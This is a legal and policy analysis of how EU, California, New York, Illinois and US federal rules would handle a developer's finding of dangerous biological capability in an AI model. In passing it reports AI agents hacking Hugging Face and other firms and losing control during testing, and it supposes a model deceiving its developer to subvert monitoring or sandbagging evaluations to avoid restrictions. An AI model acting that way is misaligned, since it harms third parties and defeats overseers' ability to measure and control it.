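Article 2 of the AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer with an unreleased model can rely on the research exclusion in Article 2(8) and on recital 97, which says the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used solely for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu, *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models*, 2024). The Commission's powers do not cover a model outside that definition.

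The Commission has suggested that a company may have to deal with a model's risks even if it does not offer the model in the EU. In April 2026, Anthropic was offering its Claude Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to a small group of companies but not yet in the EU. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that there was an obligation to deal with risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to ICT Business' *Anthropic and EC Discuss AI Models*. He was speaking of Anthropic's commitment to the Code of Practice, so his remark is weak evidence of what the AI Act requires from a company that has not signed the code.

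The Commission's case is strongest when a European launch is close. An order to keep a model off the market makes sense only if it can come before the model is on sale, and the procedural regulation provides for such an order. The phrase "restrict the making available" in Article 93 can also apply to a future sale. If the developer plans to sell the model only in the United States, or to keep it for its own staff, there is no European supply to restrict. The Commission cannot stop a launch in another country, though it may have some influence over a company whose other models earn money in Europe.

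### Products built on the model

A model usually reaches the public inside a product, such as a chatbot, which the Act calls an AI system. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check product safety in each member state, supervise many of these systems but do not enforce the rules on the models inside them.

The July 2026 amendments to the Act reduced the role of national authorities for the best-known products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone now supervises a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, including AI in the administration of justice, law enforcement, border control and finance, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary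 by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

If the example developer sells its model through its own chatbot, the AI Office therefore supervises both the model and the chatbot. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people when it investigates systems under its exclusive supervision, which gives officials an extra way to investigate the developer. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such powers for models.

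If another company builds a laboratory assistant on the example model, the national authority would normally supervise that product. Article 79 of the Act lets the authority examine a system that presents a risk and, if the system breaks the Act's rules, require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. Article 82 also allows action against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. However, a general laboratory assistant would probably not count as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. At most, the authority could remove that one product, and the model would remain available through others.

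Some countries may not be ready to do even that. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue or intensify them after August, when the AI Office's enforcement powers were due to begin. Its long negotiation with Anthropic over access to Mythos shows how little it could do without formal powers. According to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*, by 11 May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access in any concrete way, while OpenAI had offered access to its new model unprompted. IAPP's *OpenAI grants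 European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier said that month that once the enforcement powers began, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed.

In early June, before the US order, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. The offer needed approval from the US government, which had at first opposed sharing the model with foreign governments, according to Digi24's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat*.

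Accounts differ on whether ENISA got to use the model before the order. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that Anthropic gave ENISA access at the start of June. But on 1 July the Commission said that the invitation had not yet led to effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commission's statement is the better evidence, since it was a party to the talks. The EU eventually got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months late according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

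Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model under Article 92 to evaluate it, and to fine a developer that refuses. But a US company could receive such a demand while a US order forbids it to share the model abroad. Articles 92 and 101 make no exception for this, although the company could argue that its refusal was not intentional or negligent.

The Commission first used its formal powers in late August, when it sent requests for information. Mondaq dates them to 29 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because its author, Mätzler, represents developers that deal with the AI Office. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. More than 30 other companies, which had not published summaries of their training data or joined the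 informal talks, received questions about training data and copyright.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". That could mislead a recipient, because when the AI Office supervises an AI system, a company may lawfully leave a "simple" request unanswered. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests. Under that article the developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

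Political pressure for stronger action grew after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those events. The reported investigation also followed attacks on real companies, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission would respond to a laboratory result.

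### The example finding and the Commission's powers

In version A, what the Commission can do depends on the company's plans for the model. If only staff will ever use it, the company can say that the Act does not yet apply, and there is no European supply to restrict. If a European launch is weeks away, the AI Office can open a dialogue and ask for a binding promise to delay. It can also demand access to test the model, though the company might challenge in court whether it must comply before release. An emergency order would require an apparent breach, and the company has probably not committed one if it has recorded the result and is still working on safeguards.

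In version B, the Commission has every power in this chain, unless the model is old enough to have until August 2027 to comply. Officials would probably start with talks and a request for the trial data, then test the model with and without its safeguards. If the safeguards failed, the Commission could demand better ones under Article 93(1)(b) or a restriction under (c). Its tests would have satisfied the evaluation requirement on either reading of (c), and the failed safeguards would be good evidence of a breach of Article 55. If the safeguards held, a withdrawal would be hard to defend, even though the model without them could still triple a novice's chance of success.

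In version C, the evaluator's figures are not enough under (b), because the serious concern must come from an evaluation under Article 92. The scientific panel could start the process by using the figures for an alert, and the AI Office could then repeat the test. The Commission might want to appoint the same evaluator to do this, but recent paid work for any developer would count against its independence. If (c) does not depend on (b), the Commission could rely on the evaluator's figures directly. It would still have to explain why nothing short of a restriction would be enough and, unless the case was too urgent, hear the company first.

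## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Many of the developers that the AI Office supervises have their headquarters in California. The state's main law for them, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The example finding is not a reportable incident, but the state may still learn of it from a periodic summary, a published report or an employee. California cannot block a release based on the finding alone. New York's legislature voted for a ban on unsafe releases in 2025, but the final law omits it.

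### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later changes, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That is ten times the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train such a model. It is a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The example company is well above both thresholds.

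In late January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI was a large one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Training runs have grown since, so the list is probably longer now.

Most of the Act's duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

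- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyber-attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The example finding could well reveal such a risk. The company could respond that one laboratory milestone falls far short of a weapon that kills 50 people. It could also argue that help for novices is not "expert-level", but that phrase describes the help, not the person who receives it.

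The Act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The trial is some evidence against applying this exclusion, because the comparison group could use the whole internet and did much worse. For example, if the model helped by spotting mistakes in a novice's own procedure, no website would have offered the same help.

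### When a developer must report to Cal OES

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES, a term that covers four kinds of event. Knowing of a catastrophic risk doesn't by itself create a duty to report it.

| Event | Must someone have come to harm? | Does the example finding fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Yes | No |
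| Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Yes | No |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Yes | No |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Only if the model had hidden its ability |

The amount of harm required for the second event is somewhat unclear. If someone used a model in an attack that killed ten people, the company could argue that a risk of more than 50 deaths had not materialised. The state could reply that any harm from such a risk counts. Under either reading, a laboratory result that harmed no one would not qualify.

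Only the event involving deception can happen without harm. The model must have deceived its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, so lying to a customer does not qualify. The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a company need not report a model that lies in a test of whether it will lie. The example does not meet these conditions, because the model openly answered the novices' questions and the company saw what it did.

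The answer would change if the model had deliberately given poor answers on the company's earlier biology tests to avoid tighter restrictions, and engineers later discovered this. Those tests were meant to elicit biological knowledge, not deception, so the exception for evaluations would probably not apply. The novice trial would then be strong evidence of the increased risk that the definition requires, and the company would have to report.

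The legislature seems to have wanted reports to cover more than this. It wrote in the Act's findings that timely reporting lets the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. The Act also requires courts to interpret it liberally. Someone who wanted the example finding reported could rely on both passages, but the argument is weak because the definition is a closed list of four events, and a statement of purpose cannot add a fifth.

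Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Imminent danger alone does not count as a critical safety incident, so the law would not by itself require a company to call the police if it saw that a user was close to finishing a weapon with its model's help. The Institute for Law & AI similarly concludes that, except in cases of deception, the 24-hour rule will probably apply only when some harm has already happened and more is imminent.

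Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public, according to the codified section on Counsel Stack. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the federal government.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also fits the list poorly. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so the state would have to argue that OpenAI's agents had used deception in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, asks for advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as one incident the change would cover. The order does not mention dangerous test results, so an amendment limited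 to Newsom's request would not cover the example finding.

### Summaries, public reports and safety frameworks

A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. They are the only regular reports to the state that can arrive before a model is on sale and before anything has gone wrong.

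The summary might omit the biological finding, because it covers only risks from the company's own use of the model, and the trial measured what outsiders could do with it. The Act's example of an internal risk is a model getting around the company's oversight. Cal OES could argue that an employee might misuse the model as easily as a customer could. The company could reply that its assessment of novices concerned a future public release. It is also uncertain whether the risk of theft would justify including the finding, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk lists the "storage" of a model separately from its "use".

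The finding is more likely to become public at release. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report on its website. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk under its safety framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The company does not have to send the report to Cal OES, so officials must look for it themselves. They may not see it until the day of release, because the Act allows the company to publish it then.

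The published version could be brief, because a developer is allowed to remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. If a trial shows how to get a novice through a sensitive laboratory task, public safety would be a good reason to leave out the method but a much weaker reason to leave out the result.

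After release, the developer needs a new transparency report only for a substantially modified version of the model, so a worrying trial result for an unchanged model does not require one. But the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A statement in the launch report that novices gained little from the model would be lawful if the early tests supported it, but the company could not safely repeat it after seeing the example finding.

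SB 53 also makes the developer follow its own safety framework. If the framework prohibits releasing a model above a certain biological threshold until stronger safeguards are ready, releasing it earlier would break the law. The company may change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days. A developer that raised a threshold just after a bad result would therefore have to justify the change publicly, though possibly after releasing the model.

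### Employees and outside evaluators

California protects some employees who report a danger even if no one has broken the law, which the EU's whistleblower directive may not do. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

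A scientist who ran the novice trial would probably qualify and could report the result the same day, without having to show that the company had hidden anything. The company cannot use a contract to stop such a report. If it dismisses the scientist and the scientist shows that the report was a contributing factor, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the scientist anyway. The scientist can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues.

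Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter, except any director accused in a report. The finding could therefore reach people with the authority to delay a release, even if the scientist did not want to approach the state.

The Institute for Law & AI criticises several parts of this scheme. The term "covered" employee is unclear. A narrow reading would include only members of the safety team, while a broad one could include anyone who works on information security. An employee who believes that a model might kill 49 people could be unprotected, because the threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths. The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with $2 billion in revenue,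 although an employee can also sue for damages.

The institute's most important criticism is that SB 53 leaves it to these employees to disclose a catastrophic risk. Their employer may know of the same danger and have no duty to report it to Cal OES. A conscientious employee must therefore risk a career to give the state information that the company could easily provide.

Outside evaluators are in a worse position. The institute points out that they have no protection against retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation. Nor do contractors, whom companies often use for safety testing. Evaluators that want more work also have a commercial reason to stay quiet. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous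 OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### What California's Attorney General can do

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, which depend on severity and are capped at one million dollars per violation. A company can be penalised for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited statement, or breaking its own framework. For the example company, a million dollars is 0.05% of annual revenue, compared with 3% for an AI Act fine. Having a dangerous model is not a violation, and SB 53 does not authorise anyone to order its withdrawal. The Institute for Law & AI says that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law.

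SB 53 leaves other laws in place, however, and a court could issue an order under one of them. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta is seeking orders to make OpenAI stop the practices he objects to. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

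The nuisance claim is more useful for a danger that has not yet caused physical harm. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's actions could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk. If a court accepts that a company can create a public nuisance by carelessly developing a hazardous model, a later Attorney General could use the same argument about biological weapons before anyone had built one.

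The case would still be a weak precedent for the example. Bonta's suit involves an actual break-in, testing conditions that he calls inadequate and safety promises that he calls deceptive. According to Xinhua's report of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. In the example, the company has misled nobody and no safeguard has failed. No court has yet ruled on the claims in the suit, which OpenAI disputes and considers unfair because every major laboratory has identified the same problem.

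The suit came about four months after the attack. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He can demand information this way during an investigation, so if an employee told him about the example finding, he could try to subpoena the full trial data. A court can issue a temporary order much faster than it decides a whole case, but Bonta would first have to persuade a judge that the company was probably breaking some law.

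### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A finding that a model had a dangerous capability could therefore have been enough to make its release unlawful. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed amendments that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's SB 53.

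The 2025 bill also had a wider definition of a reportable incident, which included some events that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk without harming anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights. The final definition closely follows California's, so the example finding does not fit it. The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

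Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. An auditor could come across the example finding in a developer's records, which would make it harder for the developer to keep it private. But a model can go on sale between scheduled audits.

### California's verifiers, and proposals for a power to block

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that should eventually produce more outside findings. SB 813 sets up certification for independent verification organisations, which review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to deal with them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Newsom's executive order of 18 September requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the application criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and to complete the first steps on auditors by 1 December 2027. Until then, neither law is likely to affect how the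 state learns of a finding. A verifier's recommendations are also not binding, so a developer could release the model anyway.

In a letter to Newsom dated 15 October, Anthropic proposed that if such a review finds a serious risk, "the government should be able to ask a court to block it". According to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would tell the Attorney General about the dangers they found. An Attorney General who concluded that a model might soon cause a catastrophe could then seek a court order to pause its release, the company's own use of it, or its further development.

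The letter also proposes that developers pay into a state-run fund instead of hiring evaluators directly, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026). Officials would rate evaluators on the quality of their reasoning and their record of finding risks, and could assign them to companies at random or in rotation. This would reduce the pressure that Saurous described, because an evaluator that reported bad news about a company would no longer depend on that company for its next contract.

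OpenAI sent Newsom its own letter on 20 October, supporting shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies but not court orders to block risky models, Stanciuc reports, citing Politico. Developers also have a practical reason to worry about such orders, because a judge would have to weigh disputed scientific evidence under time pressure, and a mistaken order could keep a useful model from millions of customers.

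The proposal could also look too weak. Infobae reports that the legal test is an "imminent" risk of catastrophic harm. The example finding would probably not meet that test because it contains no sign of a planned attack. An Attorney General with only the trial's figures would have to argue that selling the model to the public makes the danger imminent, since some buyers may have bad intentions.

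News reports differ on Anthropic's view of "kill switches". According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, the company opposes a requirement to build switches that shut down entire models. Infobae reports that Anthropic thinks every frontier company should be able to stop its models quickly, but that withdrawing a whole model makes sense only in extreme situations. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic wants companies to have this ability but objects to a law requiring it. Anthropic prefers narrower measures such as cutting off one customer, which would work for the example model only if the company could tell which customer was dangerous.

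Newsom's advisers went further in mid-November, recommending that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The order would take effect at once and the developer could then challenge it, whereas under Anthropic's plan a court decides before the model stops. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. CalMatters adds that the power is meant for companies that refuse to contain a system themselves.

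For the example finding, the advisers' other recommendations might matter more than the shutdown power. Verifiers would have to test models throughout training and deployment and give state regulators their unredacted findings. A verifier that obtained the example result before release would have to give it to regulators, which no current state rule requires. The advisers also want developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours and whistleblower protection to include contractors and former employees.

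None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required some developers to keep the ability to shut their models down completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

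### Whether federal law could displace these rules

Congress can override state AI laws, a step known as federal pre-emption. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. When Newsom signed his September order, he cited Congress's inaction as a reason for California to continue. A Senate proposal to let the federal government block unsafe models had made no progress by late October.

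In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must keep complying with California's SB 53 unless a court suspends it or Congress overrides it.

SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's, which developers could then follow instead. A federal rule on critical incidents could replace the report to Cal OES, but developers would still have to publish a framework and a transparency report. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's approach or treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. A federal law that barred stricter state rules could block California's proposed shutdown power before it is created.

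### The example finding under state law

In version A, the company has no incident to report in California, and will have none to report under New York's rule once it takes effect. Cal OES might receive the result in the next quarterly summary, but only if the company treats it as a risk from internal use. The company must publish a transparency report only if it deploys the model, and that report must include at least a summary of the result if the trial was part of the company's framework. The scientist who ran the trial could tell the Attorney General at once. The Attorney General could then ask questions, but would need a breach of the framework or some other law before asking a court to stop the launch.

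In version B, the model is already on sale and its transparency report is out of date. The company can leave the old report unchanged until it releases a substantially modified version, provided it does not repeat a claim it now knows to be false. Its framework may require new safeguards, and the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million if it ignores that requirement. The Attorney General would have the best case for a court order if the company kept assuring customers that the model was safe while doing nothing about the result.

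In version C, the evaluator has no duty to tell the state. It can write to the Attorney General, but a confidentiality agreement may forbid this, and SB 53 does not protect the evaluator from a lawsuit or the loss of future contracts. Cal OES's public reporting form is a poor alternative because it is for critical safety incidents, and the evaluator would have to explain why the finding counts as one. If the developer commissioned the test before release, its transparency report must cover the extent of the evaluator's involvement. If the developer commissioned the test after release, or the evaluator worked independently, nobody has to publish the result until a substantially modified version comes out.

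## Telling the US federal government: a voluntary system

No federal statute appears to require a developer to report finding a dangerous AI capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and lists mandatory testing before release as something Congress "might consider". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that a President's executive order can impose new duties on companies only by using powers that Congress has already granted.

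Developers still share a lot of information with federal officials. Several have signed testing agreements, and some probably think that refusing a request would be worse for them than accepting it.

### The reporting duty of 2023

The federal government once required developers to report findings like the one in the example. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Until official guidance on such tests was ready, companies specifically had to report results on whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors.

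The duty applied provisionally to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, so the order could cover some specialised biology tools that the EU's rules may miss. The example model was above the general threshold, and its novice trial measured the barrier that the order named, so the company would almost certainly have had to report the result.

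The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel leading developers to report safety test results. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

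Revoking the order did not change the Act, so a president could try to use it again. Section 705 lets the President obtain information needed to administer the Act, by regulation, subpoena or other means. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and emergency preparedness, so officials could argue that they can't prepare for a biological attack without knowing which models make one easier.

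A developer would reply that Congress wrote the Act to ensure industry could supply the country in an emergency, and that a trial of novices has little to do with industrial capacity. It could add that a power to survey an industry does not cover permanent supervision of commercial software. No court ruled on these arguments while the 2023 duty was in force. A single demand for existing test results would probably be easier to defend than a permanent reporting duty. Section 705 also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it, and it lets the government collect information but not hold back a model.

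### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump's own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, does not use the Defense Production Act. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to create a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The process has four steps:

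1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects classified networks, decides this after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
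4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum and come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than a month. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

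Under the order's express terms, its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore decline the review, or release its model despite worrying results, without breaking the order. But this limit applies only to that section, and agencies keep their other legal powers. Later that month the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

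Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, note that the order contains no penalty for refusing to take part. But they warn that a company outside the framework may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or become a trusted partner. These disadvantages matter less to a developer with few federal customers, which therefore has less reason to take part.

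### A biological finding under a cyber threshold

The NSA's threshold is based on cyber capability, so a biological finding, however serious, cannot make a model covered under the order. If the example model is strong in biology but unremarkable at hacking, officials have no reason under the order to examine it. If it is also very good at hacking, the NSA could designate it for that reason. Officials would then have up to 30 days with the model and could also test its biological abilities, unless the terms of access ruled that out. But the order includes no request for developers' own test results, so officials might never see the novice trial.

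This gap may be fairly narrow for the largest general-purpose models, because the same model is often strong in both fields. Anthropic's Mythos models, for example, raised both concerns. The gap is much wider for a specialised biology tool, which could give experts serious help but have no hacking ability.

The agencies' framework may be broader than the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A model that helps people build biological weapons would fit that wording. But the account comes from unnamed people briefed at the White House, and the order still makes the NSA's cyber test the basis for designation, so outsiders can't tell which definition officials apply.

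The same article reports that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A finding of dangerous biological capability is most urgent for these models, because recalling them after release would not work. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering adding open models to the framework.

### Why the framework is secret

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it told a handful of companies that it would not publish the document. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that industry had commented on a draft, but that those who saw the final version could not scan or photograph it and had to rely on memory. The final version contained no process for companies to report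 incidents publicly.

Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and noted that the document is still evolving, The Daily Signal reports. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

National security is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on purpose, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry officials most. It is a much weaker reason to keep the rules of the process secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. De Mooy cites US export rules as a precedent. The government has long published their technical thresholds, such as the key length of encryption products,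 so that companies know their obligations, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

Critics disagree about what the secrecy conceals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objects that only technology companies know what is in a rulebook meant to protect the public, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Semafor that he saw a "de facto licensing regime" in the making. Both could be right, because officials who don't publish their criteria can be lenient with one company and harsh with another.

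The secrecy also makes the framework less useful for learning about dangerous models. Semafor reports industry concern that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little about the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review or even confirm that one took place, so the public cannot check the results.

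### What CAISI's agreements add

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is a better place to report a biological finding. When the department renamed the centre in 2025, it told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity.

In May 2026 Google, xAI and Microsoft signed agreements for CAISI to test their models before release, and the centre announced that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI would continue, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after their release. CAISI can therefore assess a model's biological capabilities through its own tests and keep testing the model after its release.

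These agreements cover only the companies that signed them, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the original two did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI issued some public assessments, but De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told it to stop within days of the June order. The agreements also give CAISI no power to restrict a model. If it found the example result, it could warn the developer and alert other agencies.

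### The reviews of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages at the government's request in June 2026, before the framework existed. De Mooy describes a two-week "gated rollout", in which only approved organisations could use the model at first. By early August about 100 organisations were on the approved list for such early access, but nobody had published the criteria for joining it.

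The government had no licensing power over OpenAI. De Mooy sees no legal basis for the process in those weeks, only official pressure, and she suspects that companies complied because resisting looked worse. The government had taken Anthropic's two models offline in the same period, so OpenAI had a recent example of what a formal order could do. The rollout showed that officials can slow a release by asking. It also left basic questions open, including when the review period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends. De Mooy proposes that a developer should be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless officials name a legal power to stop it.

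The release of GPT-6 Astra came closer to the process described in the June order. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level on OpenAI's scale for cybersecurity. According to Reuters, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" classification in *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations.

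Federal law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about this finding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reports. It is not clear which agency did the testing, but Altman spoke of working closely with the "safety institutes" in the US and the UK, which suggests that CAISI took part. Under the order, the NSA's Director would have decided whether Astra was a covered model.

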